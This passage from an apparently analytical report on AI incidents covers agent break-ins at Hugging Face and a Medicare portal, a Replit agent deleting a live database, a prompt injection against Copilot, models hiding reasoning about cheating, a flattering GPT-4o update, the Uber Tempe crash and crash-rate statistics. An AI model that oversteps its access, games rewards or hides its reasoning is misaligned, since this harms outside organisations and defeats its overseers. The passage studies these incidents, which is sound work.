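All four cases in the table come from tests, and tests by outside evaluators also show agents exceeding their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%. The percentage is based on runs rather than actions because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action may be more likely to take another. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4% to 14%.

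Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, a far lower rate. The two results are compatible because the Institute counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic was looking for access to another organisation's systems, which is much rarer and more serious. The tasks and models probably differed too.

Neither figure is a rate for products in everyday use. Evaluators choose the tasks in a test, and hard or impossible tasks can provoke conduct that ordinary requests would not. Safeguards also make a large difference. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and outsiders have not confirmed it, but an agent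 with clear limits and a second model checking its actions would plausibly break into fewer systems.

A low rate can still produce many incidents if people use agents often enough. If the Institute's 8% rate fell by a factor of 100, more than 800 in every million runs would still contain an unsanctioned action. Nobody has shown that the reduction applies to the Institute's tests, so this is only an illustration.

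Tests show most directly what can go wrong inside AI companies, which use unreleased models and sometimes switch safeguards off. Hugging Face and the Australian government were outside those tests but had to deal with the consequences, although the agents were not yet a product. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. The Replit deletion happened in a service that people were using to build software.

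### Safety failure or intrusion?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an attacker. The company rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the case to law enforcement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attacker's actions as "misaligned" with the tasks OpenAI had set. OpenAI saw this as a safety failure, in which a system did something its developer did not intend.

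Australia's government and OpenAI differed in much the same way over the Medicare case. Ministers called it a hack, and Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

Each description helps with a different part of the response. Hugging Face had to close the gaps in its systems whatever the motive behind the attack, because a deliberate attacker could have used them too. But better security at Hugging Face would not stop the agents from trying the next website, so OpenAI had to change how it trained, confined and monitored them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company came to accept both descriptions, concluding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the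 models did not behave as their developers wanted) as of security.

The safety description can mislead because words such as "accidental" make the event sound like bad luck, when people at OpenAI had decided to turn off safeguards, train a very persistent model and carry on after the June alert. The security description can also mislead if it suggests that somebody at OpenAI wanted to rob Hugging Face, which no published evidence supports.

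The usual categories handle these events unevenly:

| Event | Misbehaviour by an AI system? | Misuse by a person? | An attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone opens for its owner's twin | Yes | No | No |
| A coding agent deletes a live database | Yes | Arguably, if someone gave it too much access | No |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Yes | Arguably, given how OpenAI ran the test | Yes for Hugging Face, no for OpenAI |
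| A cloned voice passes a bank's identity check | Yes for the identity check, no for the cloning tool | Yes | Yes |

The 2024 survey uses "misbehaviour" to mean a system acting otherwise than intended, which fits the Hugging Face case reasonably well. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only the targets in the test. But the company also found that it had unknowingly rewarded similar conduct during training, when agents earned good scores by probing parts of the system that were off limits. Classifying the incident only as "misbehaviour" therefore omits the fact that training had encouraged behaviour the developer did not want.

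The term "misuse" is harder to apply. The survey's definition includes using a system wrongly in a technical sense, which arguably covers OpenAI's running dangerous agents in an environment that failed to contain them. But if every inadequate precaution counts as misuse, almost any failure qualifies. It seems more useful to keep the word for people who use a system for a wrongful purpose or in a way they have been told not to, and to record poor precautions separately.

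"Attacker" causes the most trouble because it implies both that somebody entered a system without permission and that a person meant them to. Until recently the two nearly always went together, but at Hugging Face agents entered without permission and no person meant them to. The word is also ambiguous within the incident because many agents joined only after reading messages from other agents, and OpenAI lists those messages among the reasons they abandoned their assigned goal. Text that diverts an agent from its task would normally count as an attack on that agent, but here the senders were the same company's agents.

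The Agent Incident Registry already records the agent's role, the presence of an attacker and the harm separately. For intrusions by agents, recording whose permission the agent lacked and whether anyone intended the result would also help. The Hugging Face entry could then show that the company suffered unauthorised access and that nobody is known to have ordered it. Researchers could count the event under both safety and security, but only once in the total.

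An incident's label can also change as evidence arrives. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model was used in the attack and suggested it could have been either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had removed or an open model that never had any. An editor who coded the event that day would reasonably have chosen misuse by an unknown criminal. After OpenAI's statement five days later, the editor would have chosen misbehaviour instead. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor from 20 July, attributes the breach to the system's "malfunction or misuse". That was a fair summary of what the public knew, but it does not let anyone count the incident under a single cause.

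Hugging Face learned that the break-in had begun as a test only because OpenAI investigated its own agents and got in touch. Other break-ins by unidentified AI agents may also have begun as tests, and a victim's logs may not be enough to distinguish these from crimes.

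## Finding the causes of an incident

Investigators try to find out why an AI system didn't act as intended and why nothing stopped it. The label "misbehaviour" explains neither, so it gives an engineer little to fix. Investigators put events in order, work out which conditions made a difference and rule out the rest.

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Driving systems have changed greatly since then, but the case has an unusually complete public record. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US report, draws on sensor data, video of the car's operator, phone records and tests at the site. The case also shows that "misbehaviour" can be a poor description of a system's part in an incident, because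 the software held back hard braking in the last second before impact, as Uber had designed it to.

### The Tempe crash

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking.

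| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, changing several times | Nowhere, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
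| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it ignored her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person who had been walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object with no history. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. But Uber knew that people did this. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

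Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking within set limits could avoid the collision entirely. Otherwise, it slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

The delay was only part of the problem, because the system also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, but with this limit still in place, the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit.

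Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy.

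The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed no such activity, and her account with a video service had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to react.

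Investigators then looked at how Uber supervised its operators. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting two people in each car. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so the company had good reason to expect more cases. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

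The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, as contributing factors. It ruled out operator fatigue and mechanical faults.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the harmful event and works backwards. At each step, the analyst asks what had to go wrong for the event above to happen. An AND gate means everything directly below it had to happen, while an OR gate means any one of the things directly below it would have been enough. The simplified tree below arranges the findings from Tempe.

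```
Car hits pedestrian [AND]
|-- Pedestrian crosses in front of the car
|-- Uber's software does not stop the car [OR]
|   |-- It predicts her path too late
|   `-- It does not brake hard enough
|-- Volvo's emergency braking does not stop the car [OR]
|   |-- Uber has switched it off
|   `-- It fails to detect her in time
`-- Operator does not stop the car [OR]
    |-- Operator is looking away
    `-- Operator is watching but reacts too late
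```

This tree contains eight minimal combinations of failures that lead to the crash, since each of the three OR gates has two inputs. All four branches under the AND gate had to occur for the crash to happen, so stopping any one of them would have prevented it. Fixing a single item under an OR gate may not be enough. For example, if Uber had left Volvo's system on, the system could still have missed the pedestrian.

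Every branch of the tree was necessary for the crash, so the tree gives no basis for calling any one of them the main cause. An investigator needs another standard to single out the operator, such as who was responsible for preventing the crash.

Engineers also use fault trees to estimate how often an event will occur. If failures $A$ and $B$ are independent, the rules are:

$$P(A \text{ AND } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$$

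$$P(A \text{ OR } B) = 1 - (1 - P(A)) \times (1 - P(B))$$

Suppose driving software mishandles one in 1,000 crossing pedestrians, and the operator misses one in ten of these failures. With no other protection, the car hits one in 10,000 crossing pedestrians.

The assumption of independence is often wrong when a person supervises a machine. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, an effect known as automation complacency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Uber had halved the software's failure rate to one in 2,000 crossings, but operators had then relaxed and missed three failures in ten. The car would hit 1.5 pedestrians in 10,000, which is 50% more than before. An analyst who multiplied the new software failure rate by the old operator error rate would wrongly predict an improvement.

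### Missing constraints

System safety approaches the same crash differently. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, quotes Nancy Leveson's definition of the field as the management of hazards through "analysis, design and management procedures". Dobbe reports that Leveson objects to explaining accidents as chains of events because such explanations tend to stop at technical faults and operators' mistakes. Her method is to identify which constraints should have kept the system out of danger and who was responsible for enforcing them.

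A controller is anything that enforces a constraint, whether software, a person or an organisation. It needs the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, an accurate model of what it controls, and a goal that includes the safety constraints.

In the Tempe crash, every level of control either lacked observations it needed or relied on a flawed model. The software could detect the pedestrian, but its model of pedestrian movement didn't include people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator could brake but wasn't watching the road. Supervisors could have watched the operator on video but seldom did, and Uber's managers assumed operators were always attentive, though their own disciplinary records showed otherwise. Arizona could stop the tests, and its governor did so eight days after the crash. Before then, the state had not asked for a safety plan, so it had little to observe.

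This analysis changes what to do about the operator. Dobbe repeats Leveson's point that operators' errors are a product of their work environment, and warns of hindsight bias, the habit of judging people by what later proved important. Watching a television show while testing a car is hard to excuse, but dismissing the operator would have left the next one alone with the same dull task and almost no supervision. Uber later restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

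The two methods overlap, since an analyst could add the missing second operator to a fault tree. In practice, they differ in where people tend to stop. A fault tree can seem finished once it reaches "operator is looking away", whereas a search for constraints continues up to the company and the state. That search has no obvious end. Investigators at Tempe could go on to the federal regulator, which had set no safety standards for automated driving. A list of missing constraints also doesn't show how much difference each would have made. Measuring that requires a test like Volvo's simulation.

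### Causes of agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of thinking to agents. It sorts possible causes into three groups and links each to the evidence an investigator would need. In the table, "scaffolding" means the code that connects a model to its user and tools.

| | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
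| Meaning | Features that stay the same from one use to the next | Conditions of the particular task | Flaws in how the agent carries out the task |
| Types | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | Task definition, tools, information | Errors in observation, understanding, decision-making or action |
| Example | The scaffolding doesn't filter out malicious text | A web page contains hidden instructions | The agent follows those instructions instead of the user's |
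| Main evidence | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, record of changes | User's prompts, text the agent read, and the tools' versions, permissions and errors | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

The agent's reasoning, responses and actions can also help establish the other two kinds of cause, system and contextual factors. Cognitive errors result from these factors and are closest to the harm. The category covers only flaws visible in an agent's output or behaviour, so the word "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

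Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four types of error with a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. The assistant makes an error of observation if it overlooks existing code and writes the same thing again. It makes an error of understanding if it doesn't realise that a subscription requires repeated billing. It makes an error of decision if it builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. It makes an error of action if its plan is sound but it forgets to handle failed payments.

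The groups also help identify the different people who could fix the problem. If an agent sends private data to a stranger because of a malicious web page, the developer can improve the filtering, while the company using the agent can block the page. Some factors belong to two groups. A badly chosen reward, for example, is part of the system and also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever label leads to a useful correction.

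The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, an exploit in which a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data. The contextual factor is clear, because the malicious e-mail was in an inbox that Copilot could read. The scaffolding also failed to block the e-mail or the outgoing data, though Microsoft has not published the scaffolding's full design. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might solve only the first problem. Investigators would need the e-mail, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out which error occurred. They would also need a record of Microsoft's changes to judge its repair.

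An AI agent's written reasoning isn't conclusive evidence of why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced an answer. In other research, models penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore check an agent's stated reasons against what it did, much as the NTSB checked the operator's account against the tablet's records.

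### What investigators usually lack

The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded nearly everything. An AI company may have deleted the equivalent records before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of data retention entirely.

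Keeping logs for only a short time protects users' privacy but leaves little time to notice an incident. OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Medicare portal while reviewing old records. Automated monitoring doesn't always catch incidents first. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent handles money.

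Investigators also need to know which version of the system was running. The NTSB recorded the software version in the Uber car. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight, so investigators who test it a week later may be testing a different system. Developers therefore need to keep the old version and a record of what changed.

An AI system may not repeat a failure even when investigators run the same version on the same task. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the web pages or files that an agent used may have changed. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 1% of runs. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the fault ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and would need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failure to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence that it had some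 other cause. Investigators are more likely to reproduce an incident if the random seed, the settings and the state of each tool were saved.

Agents that work together create further gaps in the evidence. One company may supply the model, another the application and a third the tools, and each sees only its own part. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems agents now use may not let investigators trace what happened. If one agent acts on a false message from another, its log may show only a reasonable response, and investigators would need the other agent's log to find where the falsehood began.

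The developer usually controls most of this evidence. At Tempe, Uber supplied the driving data, but the NTSB could compare them with data from the car's factory-installed recorders. It also had phone records from the police and its own observations of the street lighting. After the Hugging Face breach, METR's investigators had to rely on transcripts that OpenAI held. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators, including on-site work with the model in serious cases. They acknowledge that regulators may lack the expertise to use this access, and that confidential findings may never reach the public.

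Even full access to a company's records may not be enough to establish what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had all its own records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

Official reporting forms do not yet ensure a detailed account of an incident's causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, people filling in the European Commission's form first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give definitive causes in a final report. The OECD's framework calls for more detail at the start, including whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor and whether people relied on it too much. More detailed questions help only if the person filling in the form has the evidence to answer them.

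### Causes inferred from press reports

Pittaras and McGregor point out that mandatory incident reports in aviation have long come with analytical findings. Researchers who study AI incidents mostly have to infer causes from public accounts, and some now use language models to do this. Sidhu and colleagues describe 2024 work by Simon Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes from incident reports and analysed them with fault trees. They cite it as a demonstration and give no figures for its accuracy.

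A model that reads a press report can't recover facts that the journalist never had. Uber's internal data showed that the Tempe software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. Without those data, a model might reasonably list the cause as "failure to detect a pedestrian at night", which is wrong because the sensors detected her in time. If the journalist had relied on the operator's account, the model might also have listed the tablet as a cause.

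Labels by human experts have the same limitation. Ezell and colleagues give the example of Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The AI Incident Database lists the cause as "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data were skewed. With more information, an investigator of such a case might find a cause that a developer could correct, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

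Testing the model on incidents that had a full official investigation, like Tempe, would be better than measuring its agreement with human coders. Researchers could give the model only the news stories from the first few days and compare the causes it identifies with the investigators' findings. These incidents are scarce and mostly involve vehicles, so a good result might not apply to chatbots or agents.

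Until someone runs such tests, inferred causes are most useful as a list of possibilities to check. A company investigating its own agent could have a model read reports of similar incidents and suggest branches for a fault tree, then use the agent's logs to rule out the wrong ones. Counting inferred causes across thousands of press reports is much harder to justify, because the most common "cause" may be the one a model can most easily infer from a short news story.

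## From incident counts to rates of harm

A year with more recorded AI incidents isn't necessarily a more dangerous year. People may have used AI more, or databases may have picked up a larger share of what went wrong. The number of records depends on three quantities:

$$R = E \times h \times s$$

$R$ is the number of recorded incidents. $E$ is exposure, the amount of use (or number of people) for which harm was possible. The harm rate $h$ is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and $s$ is the share of those events that gets recorded.

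The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a chatbot | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Share recorded | 10% | 15% | × 1.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The number of records triples, although each conversation is half as risky as before. The rise does reflect a real increase in harm, because the number of harmful events doubles. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot needs the harm rate, and a health service that treats the victims needs the total number of harmful events, but the count of records gives neither figure.

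The recorded share is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record of it and get the record to someone who reports it. The report then has to enter a database, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If an event has a 70% chance of passing each stage, its chance of being recorded is $0.7^6$, or 12%. At 80% per stage, the chance is 26%. Small improvements at each stage could therefore double a count without any change in harm.

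The share also differs between types of harm. It is probably low for harms that develop slowly, such as the growing dependence on chatbots that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes in children. Sometimes one event produces several records. The OECD's monitor groups news articles over a rolling four-day window, so a story about a lawsuit months later may appear as a new incident.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for some of this. It estimates how long reports usually take to arrive and adjusts recent figures upwards. For example, if only 60% of a month's incidents normally reach the database within three months, 30 records at that point suggest a final total of 50. It also uses Google search trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention. The search-based correction needs care, because people may search for a danger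 more often when the danger itself has grown.

### Asking a precise question

The method Mengesha and colleagues published in 2026 begins with a "monitoring question" that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. They took the idea from medicine, where researchers define the patients, treatment and outcome before they look for evidence.

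Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 and 2025

In this question, "harm" means a bad response, whether or not the user is then injured. A question about teenage suicides would be equally valid, but answering it would require different data and could lead to the opposite conclusion.

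The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census figures combined with a survey of how many people encounter scams |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | A panel's lowest and highest estimates |
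| 4 | No estimate | Experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Good harm data can't make up for a guess about exposure.

### How 12 records became 110,025 harms

News-based databases can provide a minimum figure for harm, since the events they record presumably happened. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for incidents that fitted their question and estimate how many harms each one involved. It found two matching records for 2024, both individual suicides, and estimated two harms in total. For 2025 it found 12 records and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

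Six of the 12 records describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave bad responses. The other three are composite records, which describe a general pattern rather than one event. Two of the composite records account for almost all of the increase. One is based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

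Neither of these records counts what the question is about. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts counts towards exposure, and counts towards harm only if the chatbot responds badly. A harmful chatbot character might have had one conversation or a million. By default, the model receives only a record's title, description and alleged parties, so it is unlikely to detect such differences.

The jump from two to as many as 110,025 therefore reflects a change in what the records contain. It is not evidence that harm grew 50,000-fold, or that it grew at all. The method's own rules are to draw no trend from a database if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues still mention that the database figures point in the same direction as their main estimate, but this adds very little support for that estimate.

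The OECD's monitor had the same problem. The model found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite records, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Another of their examples was wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The AI Incident Database had six matching records in each of 2022 and 2024, but the estimated harm rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, which compiles such cases, documented two in each year.

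### Estimating the conversations nobody reported

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on OpenAI's report that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all US chatbot users, estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million a week in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

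OpenAI had also published how often its models gave "undesired" responses in difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers estimated from its charts that the rate was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They applied these rates month by month and estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by two thirds, but the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%.

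The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI tested its models on conversations it chose for being challenging, and a model should do better in ordinary ones. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, whose share of users was falling. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are drawn to chatbots that play characters and tend to agree with their users. Those chatbots could have become more dangerous while chatbots improved on average.

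The fall in the harm rate is better supported than the totals, because errors that stay the same from year to year largely cancel out. But it still depends on OpenAI's measurements of its own models.

Comparing whole years also hides a sharp change in August 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, there were roughly 135,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and 130,000 in December 2025, although the number of users grew sevenfold. The yearly total rose mainly because usage grew for seven months of 2025 before the better models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

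### Four trajectories and a simulation

The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating: keep monitoring, in case safeguards fail | Escalating: investigate and act urgently |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding: continue the current approach | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |

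The chatbot case is classed as "Mitigating", which can mislead because the label describes the risk per conversation, while the yearly total of bad responses was still growing. A "Concentrating" problem that hurts many people can also deserve more attention than an "Escalating" one that hurts few, so the category should always appear with the estimates behind it.

Uncertain estimates could put a question in the wrong category, so the method runs a simulation. The analyst gives each estimate $\bar{X}$ an uncertainty factor $u$. With a factor of 2, the true value should lie between half and double the estimate 95% of the time. The computer then draws many possible values:

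$$X = \bar{X}e^{\sigma Z}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln u}{1.96}$$

Here $Z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Each draw produces a harm figure and an exposure figure for both years, and from these the computer calculates two trends:

$$\Delta E = \ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}, \qquad \Delta \hat{H} = \ln\frac{H_2}{H_1} - \Delta E$$

$\Delta E$ is the change in exposure, and $\Delta \hat{H}$ is the change in harm per exposure. In one draw, harm might rise from 2 million to 5 million while exposure rises from 4.5 million to 10 million. Harm has then grown faster than exposure, and the draw counts as "Escalating". If either $\Delta E$ or $\Delta \hat{H}$ is between −0.05 and 0.05, a change of about 5% or less, the draw is "Unclassifiable".

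For the chatbots, the researchers used a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. With these inputs, about 82% of draws are "Mitigating" and 14% "Escalating". The method then corrects for doubt about the direction of each trend. For each trend, it subtracts the smaller percentage from the larger, which leaves about 69% for harm per exposure and almost 100% for exposure. It multiplies the two to get the share that remains classifiable, about 69%. The published result is 58.6% "Mitigating", 9.8% "Escalating" and 31.6% "Unclassifiable".

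The uncertainty factors are rough judgements, so the results are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the error would cancel out of the harm rate. Independent draws don't cancel in this way, so the simulation overstates that part of the uncertainty.

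The incident records barely affect the result. The simulation rules out any harm figure below the number already recorded, but even 110,025 is far below 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and companies' own data are needed for harms this private or diffuse. Incident records are still useful for deciding what to ask, since they describe how individual conversations went wrong.

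### Driverless cars

Automated driving has much better data. US regulators require companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and at least one company publishes its mileage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles even though the count almost doubled.

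The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation based on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which the researchers put midway between 49% and 68%. The two ends of that range give rates of roughly 4.4 and 7.5, both below the 2024 rate. A change in the reporting rules is a more serious problem. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. An amendment that year raised the damage threshold, so some of the apparent improvement may come from recording fewer minor crashes.

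Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a more careful comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. They studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation off. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

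Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With 64 crashes, chance could put Waymo's rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still far below the human rate. The difference varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

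Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
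| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These rates apply only to Waymo. IIHS also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, another robotaxi company, but it couldn't calculate a rate for either without their mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases this information. The figures also don't apply to systems like Tesla's Autopilot, which need a driver to supervise them.

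### Is the comparison fair?

People and companies report crashes differently. A driver may leave a dented door unreported to avoid a higher insurance premium, while a company that leaves out a similar crash risks trouble with its regulator. To allow for this, Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower, compared with 82% with the adjustment.

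Waymo's cars also drive in different places from human drivers. TechSpot notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes at low speed tend to be less severe. But the cars mostly stayed off highways, which could make Waymo look worse in a comparison, since highways usually have fewer crashes per mile. Waymo's own benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

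Another objection is that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven with no passengers, so there was often nobody in the car to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Airbags also deploy whether or not the car is empty, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%. Empty seats therefore probably don't explain most of the difference, though they may explain some of it.

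It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted people, as well as old cars with few safety features. That is the right comparison for measuring how robotaxis change today's roads. A city choosing between robotaxis and professional taxi drivers would need a different benchmark, and Waymo says no public data exist to build one. An insurance study by Swiss Re, done with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 90% lower than for newer human-driven vehicles and 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles.

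A simpler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in a crash, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the data behind its calculations, and the IIHS study also found a large advantage using a different method. That study will get harder to repeat as the number of driverless cars grows, because it relied on reading crash descriptions by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable.

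### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Waymo lists no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but a short record without such crashes is weak evidence that they are rare.

Suppose that crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per million miles. The chance of seeing none in $E$ million miles is $e^{-\lambda E}$. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance:

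$$e^{-\lambda E} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{E} \approx \frac{3}{E}$$

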